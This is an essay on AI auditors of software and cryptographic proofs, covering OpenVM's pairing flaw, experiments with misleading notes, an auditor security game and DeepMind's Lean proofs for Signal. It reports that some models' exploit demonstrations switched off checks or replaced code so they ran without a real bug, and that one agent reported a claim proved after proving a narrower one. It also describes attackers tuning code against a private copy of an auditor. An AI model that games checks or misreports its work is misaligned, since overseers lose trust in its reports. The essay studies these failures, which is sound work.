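Chaliasos and Pham (2026) report in *AI meets Cryptography 2* that zkSecurity tried to save this work by having the models demonstrate each bug with a working exploit, but found this much less reliable than expected. The models were very good at writing demonstrations that ran successfully even when the bug wasn't real. Some demonstrations switched off a security check or replaced part of the program, and working out what had been changed took longer than reading the original report. An exploit is easy to check, as the attack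 on HAWK was, only if it runs against the real program and uses only powers that a real attacker would have, and somebody has to decide what those powers are.

### A flaw that earlier scans missed

Chaliasos and Pham write mainly about OpenVM, a system that runs a program and produces a short mathematical proof that it ran correctly, so other people can check the proof instead of repeating the computation. zkSecurity scanned OpenVM with Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex 5.3 in about March 2026, and again when the next versions of both models came out. The models reported several problems as critical or high severity, but none was exploitable. After people sorted through the findings, both scans amounted to clean reports.

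zkSecurity then ran zkao for more than nine and a half hours, and it found a critical flaw in OpenVM's pairing library. A pairing is an operation on points of elliptic curves, and many proof and signature systems finish by checking that a product of pairings equals 1. The direct way to check this is to compute a number f from the points and test whether fʰ = 1, but h is so large that the calculation is very expensive inside OpenVM. The library therefore used a published shortcut. The person producing the proof supplies two extra numbers, c and u, and the software checks that

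f × u = c^λ,

where λ is a fixed exponent that makes the right-hand side cheap to compute. The shortcut is valid only if u belongs to a particular smaller set of numbers, which the software can establish by testing whether three of u's coefficients are zero. OpenVM's library left out this test. A dishonest prover could set c = 1 and u = 1/f, and the equation would become f × 1/f = 1, which is true for any f. The prover could therefore pass off any false pairing equation as true and forge whatever signatures or proofs depended on it. OpenVM's developers confirmed the flaw as critical and added the three tests.

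Chaliasos and Pham think the earlier scans failed because OpenVM's parts depend on each other too closely for a model to audit them separately. zkao compares the code with the papers behind it, which would help it find a condition that is stated in a paper but missing from the program. Their explanation is plausible, but the scans were not a controlled experiment. zkao had its own methods and a long time to search, and the results don't show which of these mattered. Anthropic's logic-bug result, where simple methods did best, is a reason not to assume that the elaborate setup explains the different outcome.

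Axiom, which offers a proving service based on OpenVM, reports that researchers had used Lean to formally verify all 45 of OpenVM's basic instructions and found no bugs in the circuits that implement them. The flaw in the pairing library doesn't contradict this result, because the library is separate code that programs call while running on OpenVM.

A clean report on OpenVM in the spring of 2026 would thus have described what two generations of models could find with a particular setup. The model that finds the most bugs can change within a few weeks. With the guidance used on CIRCL, Opus 4.6 made most of the discoveries and GPT-5.3 mostly confirmed them. When zkSecurity repeated the scan with Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, the Opus and GPT models had swapped roles. zkSecurity's *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* argues that a three-year-old audit is now almost worthless in most cases,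 even if the code has not changed.

Code usually changes after an audit. zkSecurity had audited Starknet, a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, and some of its circuits had been formally verified. In June 2026, a reorganisation of the code introduced a critical vulnerability. Axiom reports that its AI auditor caught it shortly afterwards. The earlier audit could have been entirely correct about the code it covered.

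### When a search finds nothing

Google uses a fuzzer, Fuzzilli, and an AI bug finder, BigSleep, to look for vulnerabilities in V8, the part of its Chrome browser that executes JavaScript. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) reports that over six months BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities and Fuzzilli 37, with a 25% overlap. This comparison tends to understate the overlap, so Google also tested whether each tool could have found the other's bugs, and estimated an overlap of about 60%. On either figure, if Google had used only one tool and fixed everything it reported, many of the bugs the other found would have remained in the code.

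In *Auditing in the age of (good enough) AI*, Dahlgren (2026) raises the question of what a customer gets for paying for an audit that finds no bugs. The paper describes work by the security firm Trail of Bits, which was to review the core library of Miden, a system similar to OpenVM with its own programming language and almost no tools for reading it. In the six months before the review, AI agents built a code navigator, an automatic analyser, a Lean model of how Miden executes code, and a program that translates Miden's instructions into a more readable form.

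This work on Miden's library found bugs, including a failure to check an input from the person producing a proof, who could have used it to forge signatures and steal customers' money. It also produced 95 machine-checked proofs that parts of the library compute what they should. These proofs would have been just as valuable if the reviewers had found no bugs, because each one rules out every violation of a specific property in a specific piece of code, within the formal model. Miden's developers can also reuse the tools after the next change to the code. An auditor that can't supply proofs can still report which parts of the code it examined, which kinds of bug it looked for, which AI model it used and the date of the audit.

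### Assurances and alarms

An auditor seldom starts with the code alone, and may also have notes from other tools, some of them wrong. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested how models handle such notes in 16,572 audits of C and C++ functions. They used 916 pairs, each a function with a known vulnerability and its repaired version. A good auditor should flag the vulnerable version and pass the repaired one.

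The notes imitated the output of a static analyser, a tool that examines code without running it. Some were true and others were false. False assurances described a vulnerable function as containing the safety check it lacked, and false alarms described a repaired function as lacking a check it contained. The model could disprove either by reading the function. Liu and Gao compared each false note with true notes about the same operations, so that any difference came from whether the notes were true.

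Deepseek-chat correctly flagged 75% of vulnerable functions with true notes but only 64% with false assurances. Detection also fell by 19 percentage points for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy on the repaired functions in any of the eleven model configurations. They raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 67% to 79% because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

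The models' answers suggest why. deepseek-chat disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers but false assurances in only 28%. When Liu and Gao asked it to check each claim against the code, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. So it could usually recognise a false assurance but often didn't check unless asked. Proving that a check is absent may also be somewhat harder than finding one. When the researchers counted functions instead of claims, the model refuted every false alarm in 48 of 57 cases and every false assurance in 36.

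Accuracy alone can hide this effect. A model that flags nearly everything will flag a vulnerable function whatever the notes contain. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts in its own direction, compared with true notes:

asymmetry = (increase in "safe" verdicts from false assurances) − (increase in "vulnerable" verdicts from false alarms).

The asymmetry would be zero if models followed false assurances and false alarms equally. The researchers devised this measure after seeing results from four model configurations, so they wrote down their prediction before testing it on seven new models. False assurances increased "safe" verdicts by about 11 percentage points on average, while false alarms reduced "vulnerable" verdicts by about 6. The asymmetry averaged 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24) and was positive for six of the seven models. The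 exception, Kimi K2.6, flagged 79% of functions and hardly reacted to either kind of note.

Liu and Gao tried four instructions as remedies and chose the one that did best, which told the model to treat assurances as claims to verify. It raised deepseek-chat's detection rate from 64% to 82% in the first experiment, but only from 38% to 45% on a fresh set of functions, a difference that could have been chance. Because they chose the best of four, the larger gain in the first experiment may have been partly luck.

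They then moved the checking into a separate step. One call to the model compares each note with the code, and a second call audits the code using a list of the notes that the code contradicts. On 300 unseen pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66% without reducing its accuracy with true notes. For a second model, qwen-plus, detection rose from 78% to 84%, but the increase was not statistically significant. The method doubles the number of calls.

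Most of the models in these experiments ran with their reasoning mode off, and all of them saw one function at a time, without the callers that Liu and Böhme consider essential. An agent that can explore and run the whole program might do much better. The comparison between true and false notes is still fair, since the function was the same in both conditions. The size of the effect is less certain, because deepseek-chat's drop on the 300 unseen pairs was only 6 points and not significant. Liu and Gao found a drop of 8 points for both deepseek-chat and qwen-plus after pooling the separate sets, but they had not planned that analysis in advance.

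In Liu and Gao's summary, studies of other kinds of misleading context have reached different results. Shahriar and colleagues found that all eight models they tested were susceptible. Alexopoulos and colleagues got 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities past AI reviewers, though some attempts made the reviewers more suspicious. Thornton found no significant effect on leading models in a benchmark of 100 samples, but a test of that size could easily miss a drop of a few percentage points, and it covers only one fixed collection of attempts.

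### Correct verdicts with faulty reasons

A sound explanation would make a verdict easier to trust. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026) asked two security experts to check explanations from four models. The models had examined 64 pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions for "use-after-free" bugs, in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. The paper reports that about 60% of the correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims.

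That headline figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's own breakdown. Between 19% and 34% of each model's answers relied on unsupported assumptions about code the model had not seen. Claude Sonnet 5 also cited outside facts, such as known vulnerabilities, in 44% of its answers, and 61% of those claims were wrong. If no answer had both problems, the total for Sonnet 5 is about 60%. The other three models cited outside facts in at most 2% of their answers, so their totals would be well under half. The headline 60% may include other kinds of error, but even the lower figures are high for explanations that developers might use to repair code.

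In one case, Sonnet 5 judged a function safe, citing "an accepted kernel convention" that the function would always receive valid data. Nothing in the code it was given supported this. The effect is much like that of Liu and Gao's false assurances, except that the model supplied the assurance itself.

Hu and colleagues propose that models fill in a structured record of each step, such as where the program allocates, frees and uses a piece of memory. Software can then compare most of the record with the code. They report that this exposed 87% of the reasoning errors that an AI judge missed when it read ordinary prose. They also found that faulty reasoning was as common behind correct verdicts as behind wrong ones, so the accuracy of an auditor's verdicts is a poor guide to the quality of its explanations.

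### The auditor's game

The code discussed so far contained ordinary mistakes. An attacker who wants to get a malicious program past an auditor can tailor the code to that auditor. This can be written as a security game.

1. The referee fixes the setting: where the program will run, what the attacker can send it, and a predicate that decides whether an exploit has worked. For example, an exploit might succeed if it reads a file that the attacker has no right to see.
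2. The attacker submits a program and an exploit. Before doing so, the attacker may study the auditor and run a copy of it, within a stated budget.
3. The auditor receives the program but not the exploit, and answers "safe" or "unsafe".
4. The referee runs the exploit against the unmodified program. The attacker wins if the auditor answered "safe" and the exploit works.

Requiring an exploit lets the referee decide who has won without already knowing whether the program is secure, which is the question the auditor was hired to answer. The first step also settles the disputes over CIRCL, because a missing check counts as a flaw only if some caller in the stated setting doesn't perform the check itself.

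An auditor has soundness s if no attacker within the budget wins with probability greater than s, so a smaller s is better. Its completeness, c, is the probability that it passes a secure program from an honest developer. Soundness alone is easy to achieve. An auditor that rejects every program has s = 0, but it also has c = 0, so nobody could release software. An auditor that passes every program has c = 1 and s = 1. One that ignores the code and passes programs at random with probability q has c = q and s = q. A useful auditor needs c to be well above s.

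Liu and Gao's results without any notes allow a rough comparison of two models. deepseek-chat judged 55% of vulnerable functions and about 73% of repaired ones safe. For deepseek-flash, with reasoning switched on, the figures were 22% and 36%. It passed fewer vulnerable functions mostly because it rejected more functions of both kinds. If half of a set of functions are vulnerable, a "safe" verdict from deepseek-chat lowers the chance that a given function is vulnerable from 50% to 43%, and one from deepseek-flash lowers it to 38%.

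As with ε, experiments can give only a lower bound on s, so s can be higher than these pass rates for vulnerable functions. If an attacker had exploits for the functions and submitted one at random, deepseek-chat would let it through 55% of the time, so s is at least 0.55. An attacker who first tried the functions on a private copy of the model could submit one that had already passed. The researchers ran the models at a setting that makes their answers nearly repeatable, so this attacker would win almost every time.

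### Running the audit again

Because one audit may miss a bug, a user can run several and accept the program only if none of them finds a problem. If each run independently has a 30% chance of detecting a certain bug, the chance that ten runs all miss it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%. After twenty runs it is below 0.1%. Running ten mediocre audits can therefore be very effective against ordinary mistakes.

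Repeated runs also produce more false alarms. If each run wrongly flags a secure program 5% of the time, ten independent runs all pass it with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. At deepseek-chat's false-alarm rate of about 27% for repaired functions, all ten would pass it only about 4% of the time, so the combined auditor would reject almost everything. Someone can restore completeness by checking the flags and discarding the false alarms, but zkSecurity already lacks enough experts to do that checking.

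The 2.8% applies to a bug that every run has a fair chance of finding. If d is the chance that one run detects the flaw in a program, k independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − d)ᵏ. An attacker who can run the auditor privately will look for a program with d as close to zero as possible. If d is zero, additional runs don't improve the chance of detection.

An auditor's blind spots matter even when nobody has planted a bug. Suppose that 90% of the bugs in a collection of programs each have a 30% chance of detection per run, and the other 10% are invisible to the auditor. A single run would find 27% of all the bugs on average. Ten runs would miss 12.5%, including all the invisible bugs, rather than the roughly 4% (0.73¹⁰) expected if every bug had a 27% chance of detection per run. About four in five of the remaining bugs would be invisible, so further runs would find very few more.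 An attacker who searches the same programs with a different method may find them easily.

Using auditors that fail in different ways helps more than running one auditor again. Groß draws this lesson from V8, where he recommends both fuzzing and AI analysis. A newer auditor has a further advantage against planted bugs, because an attacker who hides a flaw in a widely used library in March cannot see the models that will audit it in September. This helps only if defenders run the new model before the attacker uses the flaw.

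zkSecurity admits that its AI auditors missed some bugs that the firm found later, but calls this irrelevant from the point of view of both attackers and defenders. For attackers it is, because they need only one bug. For defenders it matters a great deal if they take the end of the findings to mean that the code is safe.

zkSecurity's stated aim for zkao is narrower than "secure". In its account of the CIRCL audit, the firm describes the goal as continuing until "no bugs remain that other AI tools can find". This comes close to defining an attacker as someone who relies on the AI tools available at the time. A formal definition would also need to limit how long that attacker may search and bound the chance of success. Even without those limits, anyone can test the claim by running the other tools, and one confirmed bug would refute it. The claim can also become false when a new model is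 released, even if the code hasn't changed.

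## AI auditors reading cryptographic proofs

Unlike most code, a cryptographic proof comes with a statement of what the scheme is supposed to prevent, so the auditor only has to judge whether the proof is correct. That is hard enough that nobody publicly reported the error in OCB2's proof for 14 years. AI models have recently found several such errors, one within days of the announcement of the paper containing it.

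### A missing "every" in a SNARG paper

A SNARG, or succinct non-interactive argument, is a short message that convinces others that someone carried out a computation correctly. They can check it much faster than they could repeat the computation. A SNARG scheme is secure if every efficient attacker has at most a negligible probability of producing an accepted SNARG for a false statement.

Ziyi Guan and Eylon Yogev announced a preprint originally titled *SNARGs for NP from LWE*. NP is the very broad class of statements that anyone can check quickly when given the right evidence. LWE, or "learning with errors", is a problem about noisy linear equations, and much of lattice cryptography rests on it. As zkSecurity's *When LLM Review Cryptography Papers* explains, earlier SNARGs for NP needed an idealised model, an assumption that no computation could refute, or tools too demanding to implement.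 Cryptographers therefore celebrated the result.

The construction starts from a well-known recipe.

1. The prover writes a long proof in a special format, called a PCP, that a verifier can check by reading a few randomly chosen places.
2. The prover publishes a short commitment to the long proof, which is meant to prevent later changes.
3. A hash of the commitment determines which places the verifier reads.
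4. The prover reveals those places and shows that they match the commitment.

Earlier analyses treated the hash as a perfectly random function, an idealisation Guan and Yogev wanted to avoid. One difficulty is that a short commitment can't uniquely determine a long proof, because there are far more long proofs than short commitments. They therefore gave each proof a short digest, called its "shadow", which the commitment can determine.

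Computing a shadow takes a random value r. If S(π, r) is the shadow of a proof π, the definition in the paper required "perfect consistency": whenever two valid proofs π and π′ agree in the places the verifier reads,

S(π, r) = S(π′, r) for every r.

The construction achieved this for almost every r, but not for all of them. Suppose r has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values and the two shadows differ for one of them. Someone who picks r at random will almost never get that value, but an attacker may be able to search for it. The security proof assumed that an opened commitment has exactly one shadow, but at that value it can have two.

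*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (Woodruff, Cohen-Addad et al., 2026) describes the Google experiment that revealed the gap. The researchers gave the preprint to an internal Google model. Because a plain request to check a proof often produces superficial or invented criticism, they told the model to write a review, criticize and revise it, then criticize and revise it again. The model had to verify every derivation and confirm that each alleged error was real. It could call a proof complete only if it had verified every step, and otherwise had to mark the gaps.

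The final review identified the mismatch between definition and construction as fatal. Two cryptographers, Aayush Jain and Zhengzhong Jin, checked the paper independently and agreed, though they noted that the model had also flagged less relevant issues. Guan and Yogev accepted the finding, and a few days after the original announcement, Guan wrote on X that the proof had a bug they didn't know how to fix. They added a note in red to the preprint and eventually withdrew the claim about LWE while keeping other results. The retitled version, *SNARGs for NP via Fiat–Shamir in the Plain Model*, has a more general theorem about any language that has a suitable PCP with shadows, but it assumes such a PCP exists, where the earlier version tried to construct one.

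This catch was impressive because the error lay in one word of a definition that the construction nearly satisfied. But it is a single success that Google chose to publish. zkSecurity points out that the report doesn't say whether the less relevant issues included false positives, and that neither the model nor the full instructions are public. It is also hard to tell how much the elaborate procedure helped.

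### Scoring an auditor without a crash

When an AI agent reports a bug in a program, it can often show that the program crashes, but there is no equivalent demonstration for a flaw in a proof. Judging an alleged flaw requires reasoning about assumptions, games, reductions and probability bounds, as Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI Agents Find Flaws in Cryptographic Proofs?* This makes AI auditors harder to improve, because developers need a way to score their reports.

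The A0 system puts its scoring rules into three written "books": an audit playbook that guides the search, an answerbook that lists the known flaws in each test case, and a grading playbook that determines how much credit a report earns. For OCB2, an answerbook could record that the proof used an earlier result without checking its condition. The grading playbook would then need a rule for whether a report deserves credit if it only calls that part of the proof unconvincing. Experts rule on cases that the books don't cover and revise the books accordingly.

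*AICrypto* (2025) tested 17 models on tasks that included cryptographic proof problems with reference solutions and detailed marking schemes, and its automated grades agreed closely with those of human experts. Published research proofs have no such solutions, which makes audits of them harder to grade. If A0 finds a real flaw that is missing from the list of known flaws, a grader who follows the list will count it as a false alarm until an expert intervenes. If a proof has a flaw that neither A0 nor the experts have noticed, the proof counts as correct. Any detection rate or false-alarm rate for such a system therefore depends on which version of the list is used, and covers only flaws that somebody has already recognised.

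Results from neighbouring fields are encouraging, but the samples are small. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, used AI to check a few dozen published mathematics papers. It flagged mistakes in five, and he confirmed all five. With so few flags, up to 45% of such flags could still be false, at 95% confidence. The results also don't show how many mistakes remain in the papers that the AI passed.

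*KAPPA* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that check statistics papers using Lean. On four example papers, 17 of the 19 verdicts matched answer keys written in advance or an outcome the keys allowed. The agents also found every published error in three papers that were later corrected. The same model working as a single agent with Lean found those errors too, but it missed problems in the longest paper. It also sometimes proved a narrower statement than the one in the paper and reported the original as proved, which a reader could not have detected from the verdict alone. *KAPPA* covers 42 results in seven papers and describes this sample as too small to estimate error rates.

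### Eight constructions that failed

Some flaws in proofs are simple to test because the auditor can turn them into an attack. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, Lukasz Olejnik and Bartosz Naskrecki (2026) report that eight published constructions fail at their stated parameters or claims. AI agents proposed and tested ideas for attacks, most of which failed. For each remaining candidate, the agents had to supply an exact example of the failure, the code, a record of the run, and a control comparison to show whether the supposed flaw caused the failure. A researcher then decided whether the evidence established a break, a lesser defect or only a gap in what the proof covered.

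Controls are a sensible precaution, given that zkSecurity's models wrote demonstrations that ran successfully even when the bug wasn't real.

The simplest of the eight failures concerns a commitment scheme, in which a sender publishes a value c that hides a message. Later the sender reveals the message and some other numbers, together called an opening, and anyone can check them against c. The scheme must be binding, meaning the sender can't change the message after publishing c. The attacker wins the corresponding security game by producing one commitment and two openings that pass the check but contain different messages.

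In this scheme, the opening includes a multiplier f, chosen by the sender. Lattice-based schemes often allow one, because the proofs that accompany a commitment may establish an equation only after both sides have been multiplied by some small factor. In simplified form, the check is

f × c = f × (the value computed from the rest of the opening).

Olejnik explains in *AI grinding* that the rule allowed f to be zero. The check then becomes 0 = 0, which is true for every message. The attacker can publish any commitment and open it to any message, so the attack succeeds with probability 1 and takes almost no computation. It also undermines the proof systems that use the commitment. In some settings, excluding zero is not enough to repair the rule, because these schemes calculate in rings, where two nonzero elements can multiply to zero. The multiplier f needs to be invertible.

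The scheme relies on Ring-LWR ("ring learning with rounding"), a relative of LWE that uses rounding instead of random noise. The attack doesn't use Ring-LWR, and would work just as well if the problem were impossible to solve. Naskrecki and Olejnik observe that all the failures they report are of this kind, each one level above the supporting assumption. The problem may be as hard as everyone believes, but the construction lets an attacker succeed without solving it.

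Two kinds of flaw recur. In the commitment scheme, a public calculation multiplies by zero, which erases a relation the construction depends on and makes right and wrong openings look the same. In other schemes, the random values follow a different distribution from the one the proof assumes. One is an electronic voting protocol meant to protect voters from coercion by letting them produce fake receipts. For every permitted choice of parameters, the fake receipts differ statistically from genuine ones, so a coercer can tell them apart.

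Olejnik also describes an encryption scheme published in a journal in August 2026. He began examining it that month and found a flaw the same day. The scheme adds noise to hide its secret key, but a later encoding step removes the noise for a family of noise distributions that the scheme's stated conditions allow. In the usual case, anyone can then calculate the secret key from the public key. The claimed reduction from Ring-LWE fails because it doesn't preserve the noise distribution.

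Reductions let analysts concentrate on a few hard problems, such as LWE, which specialists have studied for years. Somebody still has to check the reduction and the construction for each new scheme, and a new commitment scheme may have had only a handful of referees. AI auditors seem well suited to checking these neglected parts, where security can depend on something as simple as what happens when a number is zero.

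The eight cases don't show how common such failures are, because the researchers chose which papers to examine. Three other targets yielded no attack, but their proofs supported narrower guarantees than a casual reader might assume.

### What a definition settles

The break of the commitment scheme can't be disputed the way the attack on InstaHide was, because anyone can check with a short calculation that one commitment opens to two messages. That check doesn't depend on how the AI found the messages or whether it understood the scheme.

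An attack can also expose a mistake in a security proof. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a set of 191 tasks in attacking real cryptographic schemes, includes KINDI, an encryption scheme with a published proof that it resists attackers who can submit ciphertexts for decryption. Claude Mythos 5 used the scheme's code to observe how decryption reacted to chosen ciphertexts, and recovered the key. When an attack wins the security game that a proof covers, either the hardness assumption is false, the code differs from the scheme on paper, or the proof is wrong. KINDI's proof contained a mistake that apparently nobody had reported before.

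A gap in a proof is harder to judge when no attack accompanies it. The SNARG definition required equality for every r and the construction provided it for almost every r, so Guan and Yogev could accept the criticism without debating what they had meant by security. Jain and Jin did not need to produce a forged SNARG to show that the reduction failed. But a failed reduction doesn't determine whether the scheme itself is insecure. OAEP received a new proof after Shoup found the gap in the old one, whereas OCB2 turned out to be completely forgeable. In 2020 Hauck and colleagues found the same bug in the security proofs of a whole line of lattice-based blind signature schemes, in which the signer doesn't see the message being signed. This left those schemes with heuristic assurance at best.

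The definition makes it possible in principle to decide whether a reported flaw is real, but doing so may still require two experts and a careful reading of the appendix.

### When the auditor finds no flaw

A clean report on a proof has the same limits as one on code. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes AI tools for economic theory, states that a verifier that fails to break a claim "does not certify it". The proof's author and the AI verifier may also rely on the same false lemma.

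A clean report can still be useful evidence. Suppose that 20% of new security proofs contain a serious flaw, and that an auditor flags 60% of the flawed proofs and 10% of the sound ones. Of every 100 proofs, it passes 8 flawed and 72 sound ones, so a clean report halves the risk of a serious flaw from 20% to 10%. That reduction is worth a few hours of computing, but a 10% risk is far from the certainty that readers associate with a proof.

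The benefit also shrinks once authors use the same auditor. Google has already used its review procedure to give early feedback to people submitting papers to STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. If authors correct everything the model flags before they publish, the remaining flaws are mostly ones it can't detect. A referee who then runs the same model learns very little from a clean report, even though nobody has tried to deceive the model.

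An AI auditor may also check the proof against too weak an attacker. *CrypFormBench* (2026) tested models on formal descriptions of cryptographic schemes, which specialised software can analyse. It reports that omitting some of the attacker's powers or a security requirement can make insecure schemes come out as "SAFE". DeepSeek-R1 made an error of this kind when translating an international authentication standard. The analysis software can still work correctly in such a case, much as the rules of BAN logic did on a version of Needham–Schroeder with no dishonest users.

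For these reasons, an AI's statement that a proof is correct is only heuristic assurance until someone formalises the proof and a program such as Lean checks every step. In the SNARG paper, formalisation would have required a proof that the shadows agree for every r, and no such proof exists for that construction. AI systems now write many formal proofs, but people still have to confirm that the formal theorem matches the intended one.

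When software checks a proof, people have much less to read because they only need to check the statement. In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, El Louadi (2026) measured the size of ten mathematical and computer science results that OpenAI published with Lean proofs in August 2026. The proofs totaled 20.6 megabytes, about 379 times the 55.6 kilobytes of statements that people had to check. But those statements included 218 definitions written specially for the purpose, and four weeks after publication, experts were still disputing whether one of the ten formal statements meant what OpenAI claimed.

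## Machine-checked proofs in place of verdicts: Signal and libcrux

In November 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind applied the same division of labour to the encryption in the messaging app Signal. AI agents wrote the proofs, Lean checked every step, and people reviewed the statements. Such a proof rules out every attack that would violate the stated property, but gives no assurance about anything else. Earlier that year, *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) had described thirteen vulnerabilities that formal verification had missed in two cryptographic libraries, libcrux and hpke-rs.

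### How AlphaProof Code works

In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used DeepMind's system of the same name on libsignal, the reference implementation of the Signal protocol. The work had four parts.

1. People and an AI agent translated Signal's security goals into definitions and theorem statements in Lean. Human experts reviewed every specification.
2. A formal model of AArch64, the machine language of 64-bit ARM processors, defined what each instruction does. The rule for an addition instruction, for example, has to say which two numbers the processor adds, where it puts the result, and what happens if the sum needs more than 64 bits. With a rule for every instruction the program uses, its behaviour becomes something one can prove theorems about.
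3. A team of prover agents searched for proofs that the compiled program has the stated properties.
4. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each step, compared every proof with the approved specification. The system accepted only proofs that passed.

The prover agents don't have to be reliable. According to lecture notes from MIT, the search for a proof can be arbitrarily complex and error-prone if the checker is small and independent, because a bad proof will fail the check. This differs greatly from zkSecurity's experience with exploits, where a model could write a demonstration that ran successfully but proved nothing about the real program.

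The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean. Antipov (2026) reports in *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались* that five people directed them for four weeks and that the compiled program contains about 140,000 machine instructions. That is roughly 46 lines of proof per instruction.

When the security writer Schneier (2026) described the project in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, a commenter asked who was going to read it all. Nobody has to read the 6.5 million lines that Lean's kernel has checked. But the proofs depend on about 26,000 lines whose correctness the kernel cannot check, some 18,000 of specifications and definitions and 8,000 describing the processor. If one of those lines is wrong, a valid proof may establish the wrong property. At a hundred lines an hour, reading them would take one person 260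 hours.

DeepMind reduced the reading further by having the agents pick out the areas that needed a second look from a person, about 1% of the codebase. This is a sensible use of experts' time, but it is less reassuring to people outside DeepMind, because the same kind of system that wrote the proofs also chose what people should examine. An outsider who wants to rely on the theorems would do better to start with the 26,000 lines.

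Most verification projects prove properties of source code, but a compiler bug can produce machine code that lacks those properties. Chaudhuri and colleagues compiled libsignal with the standard Rust compiler and reasoned about the resulting machine code, so one has to trust their 8,000-line description of the processor rather than the compiler.

### What the theorems promise

The proofs cover two parts of the protocol, PQXDH and the Triple Ratchet. PQXDH, the handshake that starts a conversation, combines a conventional key exchange with one designed to resist quantum computers. The Triple Ratchet then supplies a new key for every message. In outline, each phone computes the next key from the current one with a function that is easy to run forwards but infeasible to reverse, then deletes the old key. From time to time, the phones also mix in newly exchanged secrets.

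These two mechanisms give the ratchet its main properties. Forward secrecy means that an attacker who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages, because that would require reversing the function. Post-compromise security means that the conversation recovers after a theft, because the attacker doesn't know the fresh secrets. Other theorems cover authentication, which assures each side that it is talking to the right partner, and the secrecy of the handshake.

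According to anoni.net's news report on the proofs (2026), the attacker in these theorems can control the network and Signal's servers, and can steal long-term keys or everything that one party's software has stored. Post-compromise security has one important restriction, which is easiest to see when the property is written as a simplified game.

1. Two phones exchange messages over a network that the attacker controls.
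2. The attacker copies one phone's entire state, including its current keys.
3. The phones carry out their next key update. The attacker may watch but not interfere.
4. The attacker submits two messages of equal length. One phone flips a coin and encrypts one of them under the new keys.
5. The attacker guesses which message it was.

Without the restriction in step 3, no protocol could meet the definition, because an attacker who holds all of a phone's secrets can impersonate it during the update and agree on the new keys with the other party. The theorem therefore guarantees security against an attacker who copies a phone's keys once and then only listens, but not against one who keeps intercepting and replacing messages.

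### Perfect cryptography and real cryptography

Chaudhuri and colleagues proved some theorems in a symbolic model and others in a computational one. The two models differ enough that "proved secure" is ambiguous unless the model is specified.

A symbolic model treats encryption as a perfect box that only the holder of the key can open. The attacker has the same abilities as Lowe's intruder in the analysis of Needham–Schroeder, and can't guess a key or learn part of a message from its ciphertext. A symbolic theorem therefore holds within its model without any probabilities, and would still hold there if the actual cipher leaked every second letter. Symbolic proofs are good at ruling out errors in how a protocol's parts fit together, such as a message that the attacker can replay in the wrong place.

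A computational model works with actual bitstrings, and its theorems are standard reductions that bound an attacker's advantage under stated assumptions about the underlying cryptography.

The two sets of theorems cover different threats. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the computational proofs address only classical attackers, meaning those without a quantum computer. A separate symbolic proof shows that the handshake stays secret even from a future quantum attacker. That proof assumes perfect cryptography, unlike the computational proofs, so none of the theorems covers a quantum attacker working on real ciphertexts.

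The Triple Ratchet has a further gap. Signal added a new component, SPQR, to let conversations recover from a theft even if the thief has a quantum computer. The proof shows only that adding SPQR makes the protocol no weaker than the older Double Ratchet, not that it provides this recovery.

### Two old bugs put back

A specification can be so weak that even a broken program satisfies it. To test for this, DeepMind's researchers restored, in an isolated copy of the code, two bugs that Signal had fixed long ago. One made the software keep an unsafe session state, and the other broke the check of a public key when two users reconnected. For each bug, the agents produced a machine-checked proof that the program violated one of the symbolic security theorems.

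A proof that the security property is false is stronger evidence that the program is broken than a failure to prove the program secure. An agent can fail to find a proof because the program is broken, but also because the theorem is hard or because the agent performed poorly on that attempt.

Still, two bugs are a small test, and the researchers knew what they were looking for. Even if they had drawn the two at random from all of Signal's past security bugs, catching both would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a specification that excludes only 22% of such bugs. Repeating the test on every old vulnerability in the parts the proofs cover would be useful.

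The project found no new vulnerabilities in those parts. A bug hunt would have ended there with a clean report, but this project also produced theorems. Antipov reports that the agents did find 15 gaps and errors in an earlier scholarly analysis of the Double Ratchet, though none was in Signal's working code. Formalising an argument requires filling in every step, which seems to be a reliable way to find missing ones.

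### Where the Signal proofs stop

The verification boundary separates code covered by machine-checked proofs from code that is trusted without them. For Signal, the proofs cover only part of the software people use. DeepMind verified a small command-line tool linked to libsignal version 0.105.4, and the theorems concern one-to-one chats in which each person has a single device. The proofs don't cover group chats, the phone apps, the server software, or side channels such as timing and power use.

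Three of the exclusions concern things on which the theorems themselves depend.

The proofs do not cover key generation. A phone that picked its keys from a small set would satisfy the same protocol specification, and an attacker could try every key in that set. Infineon's chips failed this way, although the rest of their evaluation looked thorough.

The proofs assume that the basic cryptographic functions, such as the cipher, behave as specified. Others may have verified or tested those functions, but an error in one would not contradict anything DeepMind proved.

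They also assume that each party already holds the other's genuine identity key. If an attacker substitutes a key at first contact, each victim runs the protocol correctly, but with the attacker. Signal introduced an automatic key check in August 2026 to prevent such substitutions, but AlphaProof Code did not examine how the check works in the finished app.

Press coverage tended to overstate the scope of the analysis. WhatsApp uses the Signal protocol, and a 9to5Mac headline said the analysis proved WhatsApp's encryption secure too. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* points out that the work covered Signal's own library and establishes nothing new about WhatsApp's software. Antipov mentions an independent 2026 study that found differences between libsignal and the implementation in WhatsApp Web.

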